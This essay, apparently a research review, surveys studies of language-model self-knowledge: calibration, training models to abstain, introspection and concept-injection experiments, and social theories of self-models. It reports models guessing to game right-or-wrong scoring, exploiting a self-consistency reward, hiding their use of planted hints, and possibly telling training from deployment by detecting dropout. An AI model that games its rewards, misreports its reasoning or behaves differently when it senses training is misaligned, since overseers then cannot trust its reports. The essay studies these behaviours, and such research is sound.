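Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a version of this argument for whole answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They imagine multiplying the model's probability for each high-probability answer by the same factor, then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to one. If the model is overconfident or underconfident about these answers as a group, some such adjustment would reduce its loss. Gradient descent should find such an adjustment if the network is flexible enough to make it.

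The evidence mostly supports this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the pretrained models it tested were calibrated about the meaning of their answers, as well as individual words, when they answered immediately. Models with a billion weights or fewer were also well calibrated. This counts against the idea that calibration is a by-product of general ability, because larger models should then have been better calibrated. However, pretrained models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step, possibly because a model can't easily predict where a long chain of reasoning will lead.

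A calibrated model can still make false statements. If it has learned nothing about someone's birthday, it can be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a probability of about 1/365, but any date it then writes is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but people who don't know a birthday seldom write about it, so the model sees few such answers in pretraining.

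### How later training damages calibration

In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much worse calibrated after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

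Reinforcement learning that scores answers as right or wrong rewards a model for abandoning accurate probabilities. If one answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has a 0.4 chance, a model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while one that always gives the likelier answer scores 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving that answer towards 1, even though the answer's chance of being right remains 0.6. The output probabilities then no longer show the model's uncertainty, though the model might still represent it elsewhere.

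The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested chat models only in conversation, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. This looks like the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence. If a model trusts a message more because it is marked as its own, the marking could make the model's self-knowledge worse.

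Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to bluff because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. They prove that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way, which corresponds to c = 0 in the table. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

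The proof covers how tests are scored, and developers don't have to train models with the same rule. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often scores answers only as right or wrong, which directly encourages models to guess.

### Training models to admit ignorance

If the calculation is right, changing the reward should change how often models decline to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for saying "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. As predicted, changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes.

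Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to decline questions only if the model sometimes declines already. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers who varied the reward for declining found that exploration was limited on open-ended tasks. One remedy is to begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers identify the questions the model gets wrong and train it to decline those and answer the rest. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that such training can make a model decline too often or too rarely.

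Fixed examples also go out of date, because the model's knowledge changes during training. *KARL* (2026) therefore uses the model's answers to estimate what it knows as training proceeds, and adjusts the reward for declining to answer accordingly. The training has two stages, so that the model explores what it knows before it learns when to decline. Otherwise it might settle too early on one strategy, such as always declining.

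*REIN* (2026) also samples several answers to each question, and counts the question as within the model's knowledge if at least one is right. This is a generous standard. A model with a 0.3 chance of answering correctly would be right at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time, but it should decline the question if a wrong answer loses three points.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to improve self-knowledge without checking any answers. A model invented tasks that it thought it could or couldn't do, and then judged each task eight times as feasible or infeasible. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. After 30 rounds, accuracy on a test of self-knowledge rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The paper's headline gain of 28% is the relative increase for Llama.)

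These gains are weak evidence that the models' self-knowledge improved. A model that called every task feasible would receive the full reward, and the models began to exploit the scoring by inventing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, until Kale and Dhami filtered these out. The test measured whether a model judged a task the same way it had earlier, not whether it could do the task. Scores also rose by six or seven points on a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, but these test whether a model recognises that a question has no answer, not whether it recognises that it doesn't know the answer.

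### Whether calibration is a self-model

A calibrated model's probabilities carry information about what it knows. If it is asked for someone's birthday and spreads its probabilities over hundreds of dates, it doesn't know the answer. But a model can assign accurate probabilities to words without using them as information about itself, just as a weather forecaster can give calibrated chances of rain without thinking about themselves.

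Kalai and colleagues give an example in which a model apparently failed to use this information. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. Anyone comparing the answers could tell that the model didn't know the date, but it answered each time as if it did.

An outsider can measure what a model knows by comparing many of its answers, and training such as KARL's teaches the model to act on that measurement within a single answer. To do this well, the model needs some internal signal that predicts whether it will be right. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues identified a candidate in the Gemma 2 models, a set of directions in the activations that distinguished people, places, films and songs the model knew about from those it didn't. Steering along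 these directions made the chat model decline questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it had never come across. They found the directions using the pretrained model, so pretraining seems to have produced the signal, and later training seems to have taught the model to use it when declining questions.

This signal is information about the model's knowledge, and the model uses it, so it is closer to a self-model than calibrated probabilities are. But a familiar name is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the person, much as high contrast misled the monkeys about their memories. The signal may also partly reflect how famous someone is, which is public information in Hampton's sense.

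Hampton's trials without a picture suggest a way to test whether a model tracks its own knowledge. Researchers could teach it new facts about some obscure people but not about others who are equally obscure, without training it any further on when to decline. If it then answered questions about the first group and continued to decline those about the second, it would be tracking its own knowledge. To rule out familiarity with the names as the explanation, the new training text should mention the second group equally often, but without the facts needed to answer the questions.

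## Reporting one's own states and tendencies

A patient who describes a pain accurately is more likely to get the right treatment, so people often have good reason to report their inner states truthfully. Training gives a language model little reason of this kind. In pretraining, it reads mostly about people's inner states, not its own. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates answers whose writers usually couldn't see its activations, and the grader in reinforcement learning usually can't see them either. Reports of confidence are a partial exception, because a grader can compare them with whether the answers are correct. But if a model explains that it chose a word for its rhythm, it gets the same reward whether or not the explanation is true. So if models can report accurately on themselves, the ability is probably a by-product of something else that training rewards.

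### What counts as introspection

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate what philosophers call privileged access. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, whereas other people have to watch you or ask. A correct report about oneself isn't enough to show such access.

Some apparent cases of introspection in language models don't involve privileged access. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But a high temperature produces strange sentences, and later experiments indicated that the model was relying on clues in the text that any reader could use.

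*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for privileged access. If a model M1 correctly reports a fact about itself, the report counts as introspective when a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, fails to answer correctly. The test isn't conclusive, since M2 might fail to infer something that the data imply.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that an experiment can easily fail to meet this requirement. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could label new sentences correctly, apparently by consulting its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input representations of the words, before the network had processed them, and these did as well as the model. When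 Singh and colleagues chose groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common label.

Singh and colleagues' second condition is that the model must represent its own state as a state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size could be very reliable without meeting it. The condition matters for how rich a model's self-knowledge is, but even a mechanism this simple can produce a report containing information that no outside reader has.

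### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. For example, a model might be asked what the second letter of its response would be if it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would have answered "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

At first, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour from six datasets and tested them on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.5%. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o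 correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model therefore predicted itself better than the other did, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took a model that could predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it to imitate another model's answers to some questions. This also changed how it answered other questions. Its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour, even without new examples of self-prediction. The models were less successful at predicting features of long responses, such as stories. Training in self-prediction also did not make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

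The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. On this explanation, Llama begins to process the imagined question as if it were real, forms an internal representation of its answer, "Togo", and reads off the second letter. It doesn't need a stored description of its own habits, because the same network makes the prediction and would have answered the question. Ordinary training produced that network for purposes other than self-prediction. Fine-tuning then taught it to answer a further question about its own answer, so the experiment is better evidence that self-prediction is easy to train than that ordinary training produces it.

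Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 openly available models without any such fine-tuning. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so the researchers could measure directly which of two sentences it gave the higher probability, and then ask it which was better English. For each pair of models A and B, they calculated how closely A's answers followed B's probabilities. If A has privileged access, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than any other model's, even those of a near-twin. Some of the models were near-twins, differing only in the random numbers that their training started from.

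The models answered well above chance, so they understood the questions. But their answers correlated only weakly with the probabilities, at most 0.25 even within a single model. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, and they matched its own probabilities no more closely than that similarity would predict. The result was the same when models chose the next word of a text, including texts of random words, which have no right answer that could make the models agree.

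A comparison between nearly identical models can show little advantage, because their probabilities are almost the same. However, Song and colleagues also compared less similar models, and after they allowed for similarity, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected.

They suggest that Binder and colleagues' result may also come from similarity, since GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides which of them is being predicted. This fits well with self-simulation, because if a model predicts itself by running the process it would use to answer, a near-copy should be able to predict it almost as well. A model's advantage in predicting itself is real, but it comes from being more similar to itself than any other model is.

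*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion about newer models. On tests designed to exclude inference from outside evidence, the strongest models showed privileged access to their own tendencies. This ability would also be a by-product, because training did not explicitly reward self-prediction.

### Describing a tendency that nobody described

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on example decisions in which the answer was always the riskier option. None of the examples mentioned an attitude to risk, but when asked to describe how they decide between two lotteries, the models gave answers such as "risk-seeking". Models fine-tuned to write insecure code similarly described their code as insecure.

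These reports don't meet Binder and colleagues' standard, because anyone who read the fine-tuning examples could draw the same conclusion. It is surprising, though, that the model drew it without the examples in its context, since fine-tuning had only changed its weights. Song and colleagues suggest a simple explanation, which is that the pretraining data may already have linked insecure code with people's admissions that their code was insecure, so training a model to produce the code would also make the admission more likely.

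Dillon Plunkett and colleagues made this explanation less likely in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for how much each feature of an option should count. Because the weights were random, the models are unlikely to have learned to describe them from pretraining text. The models could still report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. Singh and colleagues accept that these controls were strong, but note that the models may have stored facts about themselves during fine-tuning instead of monitoring their decisions as they made them.

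Lindsey describes another experiment from 2025, in which Wang and colleagues taught a model to seek risk by training only a single steering direction. The model could still describe the tendency. This suggests how a tendency and its description could become linked, since a direction that represents something like boldness could affect both which gamble the model takes and which adjectives it uses for itself.

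If so, training produced the description without ever rewarding it. The fine-tuning examples favoured risky choices, and gradient descent made those choices more likely by strengthening a direction that the network already used when talking about risk. The description would then be a by-product, and suppressing it should leave the choices unchanged, provided that the suppression doesn't also affect the shared direction.

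### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey inserted concepts into the activations of several versions of Anthropic's model Claude to test whether models' reports change when their internal states do. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activity when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the bread pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

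A model injected with the concept of bread will tend to mention bread, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model noticed the injection. Recognising that something is unusual before the word appears in the answer is harder. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model did this and also named the concept correctly in a coherent answer. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

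Lindsey also tried to rule out simpler explanations:

- The injections might make the model more likely to answer yes to anything. But they did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no.
- The model might claim to notice a thought because this gives it an excuse to talk about bread. But it did about as well (18%) when the instructions let it talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing.
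- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random patterns did work, but they had to be stronger, and even then the model noticed only nine in 100.

The ability depended heavily on the instructions. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. So the model doesn't seem to report injected concepts reliably when it isn't asked about them.

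*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something has happened but not what it is. Their wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, and the most common was "apple". On this account, models name the right concept only because steering makes them talk about it. Similarly, in Lindsey's own experiments, a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed to notice a thought when none had been injected, and the concepts it named most often were "apple" and "elephant".

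Singh and colleagues tested whether models were detecting injections specifically. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms. In additional trials, the researchers left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual.

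This is a good objection to the claim that models recognise interference with their activations as such, but a weaker one to the claim that they have privileged access to their own states. Singh and colleagues agree that an injection leaves no trace in the prompt, so a model that detects one must be using internal information, even if it can't tell where the disturbance came from.

Human introspection has similar weaknesses. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered. People, too, may notice a preference correctly and then make up the reason for it.

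The same gap appears in models' written reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. This is unsurprising if training scores the answer and not the explanation.

### How models detect an injection, and when they learn to

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. The model denies detecting a concept by default, because a group of features in its later layers, called gates, promotes that answer. Other features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different suppressing features, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers,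 which supports the view that models can detect an injection without identifying it.

The researchers also tested whether injections only push the model along a single direction from "no" to "yes". If so, steering one way could trigger detection, but steering the opposite way could not. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and steered it from one concept towards the other, then in reverse. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, so the mechanism must be more complicated than a general bias towards "yes".

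Training strongly affects whether models report what they detect. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it gave no false alarms and detected 10.8% of injections. Removing the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse may teach it to deny having thoughts at all, even when it has detected something.

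To find which training stage was responsible, the researchers tested the successive versions of Olmo 3.1 32B and gave the SFT version small amounts of extra training. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for a model that can't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

| Version of Olmo 3.1 32B | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released SFT version | −11.5 |
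| Released DPO version | +9.8 |
| SFT version, trained further to imitate preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT version, trained further with DPO | +14.4 |
| SFT version, trained further with DPO but with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

So the model learned to detect injections from comparisons between responses, but not from imitating the better responses. The subject matter of the training data made little difference. The model still gained the ability when any one type of data was left out, and each type alone produced it to some extent. None of this training rewarded the model for detecting injections, so the ability again looks like a by-product.

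The source of this by-product is less clear, but DPO seems to have connected the answer to some evidence that the SFT version wasn't using properly. If DPO only made the model less likely to answer yes, that would explain why false alarms almost disappear, but it should also reduce correct detections and wouldn't normally turn a negative difference into a positive one.

### Recognising random noise

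Injected concepts have a meaning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has noticed a thought or has just been pushed to talk about it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this problem by using meaningless disturbances. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each activation. The researchers applied one or the other while a model read a particular sentence, then asked it a question with two possible answers. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights.

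In the easiest task, each model saw two sentences and had to identify the disturbed one. Every model reached about 80% accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. At the same strengths, the models could still say which of two sentences was about animals, whichever one the researchers had disturbed, so they weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

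When the models saw a single sentence and had to say whether anything had disturbed it, no model gave false alarms more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths that left their comprehension intact, most models detected dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. The disturbances didn't have the same effect on other questions. For example, the models rarely answered yes when asked whether an English sentence was in French.

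Anomaly detection could explain both results. The researchers found that most models gave the disturbed sentence no lower a probability than the same sentence undisturbed, so low probability does not seem to be the anomaly these models detect. They suggest that models may instead detect how far their activations are from the usual range for a given layer and word.

A third task is harder to explain this way, because the model had to say which disturbance had been applied to it. Most models did poorly, but two Qwen models became more accurate as either disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B at first strongly preferred the word "dropout", so the researchers also offered it "masking" and "jitter" as names for the two disturbances. At the highest strength, it correctly identified noise as "jitter" 86.7% of the time. Neither model showed a similar pattern with 50 pairs of control labels, such as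 "vanilla" and "chocolate".

A general alarm wouldn't distinguish between disturbances, so these two models must have had more specific information and connected it with the meaning of the words. Fornasiere and colleagues don't know how. Dropout might leave the network in a state similar to the one produced by text with missing words, and noise in one similar to that produced by garbled text. A model could then choose the right label by analogy, without having learned anything about disturbances to its own activations.

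The training history of Olmo 3.1 helps to distinguish having the information from reporting it. The pretrained version could locate a disturbed sentence better than chance, an ability that appeared late in the main pretraining run, well after the model could answer simple questions about the sentences. But it performed at chance when asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO then made it less likely to answer yes to any question without a clear answer, but did not reduce its sensitivity to the disturbance.

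Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal that something is wrong, and later training affects whether and how the model reports it. The signal can't have developed to detect dropout or noise, because the models' documentation doesn't mention either being used in their training. Lindsey suggests that a related ability, tracking how likely each word was given the preceding text, helps a network predict what comes next during pretraining. A network that tracked whether a passage matched its predictions might also react when a researcher interfered with its activations.

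Some developers do still use dropout in training, and their models might reduce their loss by detecting which information is missing and relying more on the rest. Training would then favour that detection. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that, because dropout is normally switched off after training, a model that recognised it could also tell training from ordinary use, whatever the prompt contained. They have not yet tested whether models trained with dropout are better at recognising it.

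## Modelling oneself in order to deal with others

People can't directly see what others know, want or intend. According to several theories, this is why self-models exist, but the theories differ on whether a self-model mainly helps with understanding others, cooperating with them or deceiving them. If any of these theories is right, artificial networks should be more likely to develop self-models when they train alongside other agents, or under human judges, than when they train alone.

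### Understanding others through oneself

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes reason so much better in laboratory tests than their lives in the wild seem to require. The gorillas he watched in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. He concluded that an ape's hardest problems come from other apes. An animal in a complex group has to predict rivals who are also predicting it and changing their plans in response, as chess players do.

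That paper is about intelligence in general, but Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness*, extended the argument to self-knowledge. He imagined an ancestor who couldn't observe his own mental states. To explain why he was looking in the larder, this ancestor would have to reason that he had last eaten five hours ago and was usually less fidgety after a snack. Someone who can introspect just feels hungry, and when he sees somebody else at a larder, he can guess that they are hungry too, without working out the connection from scratch. Humphrey presents this as an explanation of consciousness, but the argument requires only access to one's own states.

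Humphrey accepts that learning from outside observation could work, given enough time. Language models come close to meeting that condition, because they read trillions of words about what people do and why. They also differ from the people they learn to predict, for example in never having been hungry. His theory therefore gives little reason to expect introspection from pretraining, and more reason to expect it in agents that must predict others like themselves from few observations. Similarly, the simulated robots' self-models helped less as data became plentiful.

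Orangutans are also an awkward case for the theory. Humphrey expected cleverer species to have more complex societies, but noted that orangutans seem to be clever without having a complex society. They are the main example in Povinelli and Cant's rival theory about climbing.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers reverses the order, arguing that people first evolved the ability to interpret others, and that they know their own minds by turning it on themselves, using evidence such as their behaviour and inner speech. In *The Origins of Self*, Edwardes argues that awareness of others is widespread among primates, but that self-awareness comes from other people's descriptions of us.

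Carruthers's order fits language models well. Pretraining teaches them to interpret human writers, and later training gives them a character of their own to interpret. If nothing else happens, a model should describe itself about as accurately as a well-informed observer would, and make similar mistakes. Song and colleagues' results fit this, since each model's answers matched its own probabilities no more closely than the similarity between models would predict. It is harder to explain this way how some models detected noise in their activations, because an observer who read only the text would have no evidence of the noise.

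### Sharing confidence and exaggerating it

Rats and monkeys can act on something like doubt without communicating it. In 2014 Shea, Boldt and colleagues, in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, asked why people also put their doubts into words. A brain can learn to use its own signals of uncertainty, such as disagreement among the neurons that estimate the length of a line, but it has no access to the signals in another brain. Shea and colleagues propose that people represent confidence explicitly so that they can share it. In their example, the purpose is to tell a hunting partner how good one's own view of a rabbit is, not to infer that the partner has seen it.

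A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose two partners must choose between two options. Each has a clear view half the time, independently of the other, and is then right 90% of the time. With a poor view, each can only guess. Either partner alone is right 70% of the time. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is also right 70% of the time, so the second opinion adds nothing. If they tell each other how well they saw and follow whoever saw clearly, they are right

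0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% of the time.

Shea and colleagues report that people making visual judgements together do significantly better when they tell each other how confident they are. They predict that partners on an unfamiliar task would do worse if they couldn't discuss their confidence, and that stopping them from discussing the task itself wouldn't have the same effect. They say the evidence for their theory is still limited.

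If one partner always claims to have a clear view, the pair's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, but they follow that partner's judgement 75% of the time instead of 50%. Exaggeration therefore lowers an agent's reward if it is rewarded for the team's accuracy, and raises it if the agent is rewarded for getting its way.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people often benefit from exaggerating, and benefit more if they believe the exaggeration. Conscious liars may give themselves away, and lying takes mental effort. Someone who believes the falsehood avoids both problems, and others who discover it may punish them less. Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because the mind keeps some processes apart, such as conscious and unconscious memories. Their theory therefore predicts that people's self-descriptions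 will be wrong in a flattering direction, while more accurate information may survive elsewhere in the mind.

A language model has no face or voice that could reveal a lie, so it has less need than a person to deceive itself. But if its judges also read its reasoning, they could see a plan to mislead them, whereas a sincere mistake would look innocent.

### What the social theories predict for training

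In *On the Evolution of the Human Self*, Skowronski and Sedikides (2017) defend the broader claim that natural selection favoured the human self. Their original 1997 theory concerned the "symbolic self", abstract self-knowledge that a person can state in words, such as "I was born in Chicago". They now treat this as one of several components of the self, along with memories of particular events, the sense of having caused an action and the ability to recognise one's own body. They also think some components are more than 100,000 years old.

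Skowronski and Sedikides cite people with schizophrenia or autism as evidence that the self is useful. They argue that these people, who may have a diminished sense of self, function less well. This is weak evidence because both conditions have many other effects. Skowronski and Sedikides also warn that a useful trait may still be a by-product. Male nipples persist because they are part of the basic mammalian body plan, and a sense of self might likewise emerge from any brain with enough neurons connected in the right way. The warning applies even more to artificial networks, in which an unneeded self-model uses very few resources.

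The more specific theories make different predictions about when training should produce a self-model and how accurate it should be.

| Proposed function or origin | Training that should produce a self-model | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding others by analogy with oneself | Predicting similar agents from few observations | Good, at least for traits that the agents share |
| Sharing confidence | Joint decisions, with reward for the team's success | Good |
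| Deceiving others | Persuading judges who can detect deliberate lies | Poor, with flattering errors |
| Turning the interpretation of others on oneself | Predicting others, with no separate reward for self-knowledge | About as good as an observer's |

None of these can explain every self-model, because the Sokoban agent learned to represent its own future moves in a game with no other players. Training in a group may not be enough to produce a self-model. Liu and colleagues' teams of agents needed an additional training objective to develop an attention schema. Their experiment shows that a self-model can help a team, but not that a team's reward will produce one.

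### Networks trained to predict their own activations

A self-model might also help by making an agent easier for others to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested part of this idea. They trained networks to classify images or text and gave them the additional task of predicting the activations in some of their own layers. The total loss was

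L = w꜀L꜀ + wₛLₛ,

where L꜀ is the loss on classification, Lₛ is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual activations, and the two weights set how much each task counts. A network can reduce Lₛ by predicting its activations better, but also by changing the activations so that they are easier to predict.

The researchers expected the second effect to make the networks simpler, and they measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the output layer, since a narrower spread means more weights are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. They removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring, so that all the networks had the same structure. They trained each version ten times.

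| Task | Network | Weight on self-prediction | Effect on classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1 to 50 | Little change, except that networks with 64 or 128 units broke down at weights of 20 and 50 |
| Small colour photographs | ResNet-18, a standard image network | 0.5 to 2 | No improvement |
| Film reviews | One hidden layer of 128 units | 100 or 500 | Slight improvement |

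Self-prediction made the networks simpler on all three tasks, by both measures. The estimated number of effective parameters also fell further as self-prediction was given more weight, except in the small networks for the digit task that broke down.

This is good evidence that the additional task simplifies networks, but weaker evidence about self-models. In the digit networks, the layer to be predicted fed directly into the output layer, so the output layer could in principle have solved the task by copying its input. The networks also didn't use their predictions to classify anything, so the predictions fail one of the three tests for a self-model. Premakumar and colleagues compared these networks only with networks that had no second task, so a different second task might have simplified them too.

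They suggest that a network trained this way should be a better partner, just as lions hunting together benefit from predicting one another. They did not test this, but it fits the finding by Farrell and colleagues that a network's attention was easier to judge if the network had learned to predict it. But self-prediction hardly improved classification, so ordinary training for classification would do little to favour it. If a team's reward depended on its members being predictable, training could also make their behaviour more regular without giving them self-models.

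### Agents that predict one another

When two agents predict each other, each has to consider what the other expects it to do, which depends on what the other thinks it expects, and so on without end. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe avoid this regress because each agent includes itself in its hypotheses about the universe. If one of these hypotheses is true, the agent's predictions of itself and of others eventually become accurate.

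This condition is hard to meet because adding the first agent's strategy to the second agent's hypotheses may change the second agent's strategy. The first agent's hypotheses must then include that new strategy, which may change the first agent's strategy in turn. However, Meulemans and colleagues proved that some sets of hypotheses do contain the agents that use them.

They illustrate the consequences with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both players care only about the current round. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so the standard advice is to defect.

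Now suppose that each player thinks the other may be an exact copy of itself. Let s be the probability it gives to this, and p the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate. A copy in the same situation makes the same choice, so the expected scores are

cooperate: 2s + 2p(1 − s)

defect: s + (1 + 2p)(1 − s).

The difference between them is 2s − 1, so the player should cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy, whatever the value of p.

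Suppose the players really are copies, but each starts with s at only 0.3. Both defect in the first round. If half of all unrelated players would also have defected, the matching moves are evidence that the other is a copy, and s rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46.

This is still below one half, so both defect again. If only a quarter of unrelated players would have defected twice, s rises to 0.63 and both players cooperate in the third round. They keep cooperating because matching moves can never make the other player seem less likely to be a copy.

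If the initial suspicion is too weak, however, the players defect for ever. For example, if half of unrelated players always defect, an initial suspicion of one third or less never rises above one half. Meulemans and colleagues favour a stronger initial suspicion, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

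The main objection to cooperating with a copy is that a player's choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything. Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues instead use evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcomes a player should expect given that it takes that action, whether or not the action causes them. They chose it partly because it allows cooperation, and partly because models such as language models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily separate causes from correlations.

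An agent can use its own choice as evidence of what a copy of it will choose, because both run the same program. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues warned about, in which a model guesses where a prize is and then treats the guess as evidence that the prize is there. That inference fails because a blind guess has no connection with the prize's location. An agent therefore has to know how its choices come about before it can tell whether they are evidence of anything.

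A player only needs to track whether its moves have matched the other player's, so the game doesn't require a detailed self-model. Agents that plan fully ignore their predictions of their own actions when they choose, though versions that plan only a few steps ahead use them. The mathematics is therefore a stronger argument for knowing how one resembles others than for knowing oneself in general. Binder and colleagues found that training language models to predict themselves didn't help them coordinate with copies of themselves, which also suggests that these abilities are separate.

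Beliefs formed this way can also be stable without being correct. Suppose two players each believe the other will cooperate exactly when they do. Both cooperate, which fits the belief, so neither finds out what would happen if one of them defected. An agent's picture of itself could likewise survive if the agent never did anything that would test it.

### Training on people's preferences

Meulemans and colleagues describe the usual training of language-model agents as pretraining followed by single-agent reinforcement learning. The social pressure on such models comes mainly from the people whose preferences developers use in DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

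Raters tend to apply similar standards from one conversation to the next, so training on their scores should favour a consistent character. A model could be consistent without representing its character, but a self-description becomes useful when the model has to say what it will do and then do it. If it promises to mention any doubts and then presents a guess as fact, a rater who notices may give it a lower score. Training can remove the mismatch by changing either the promise or the behaviour, so a self-description that was false at first may become true.

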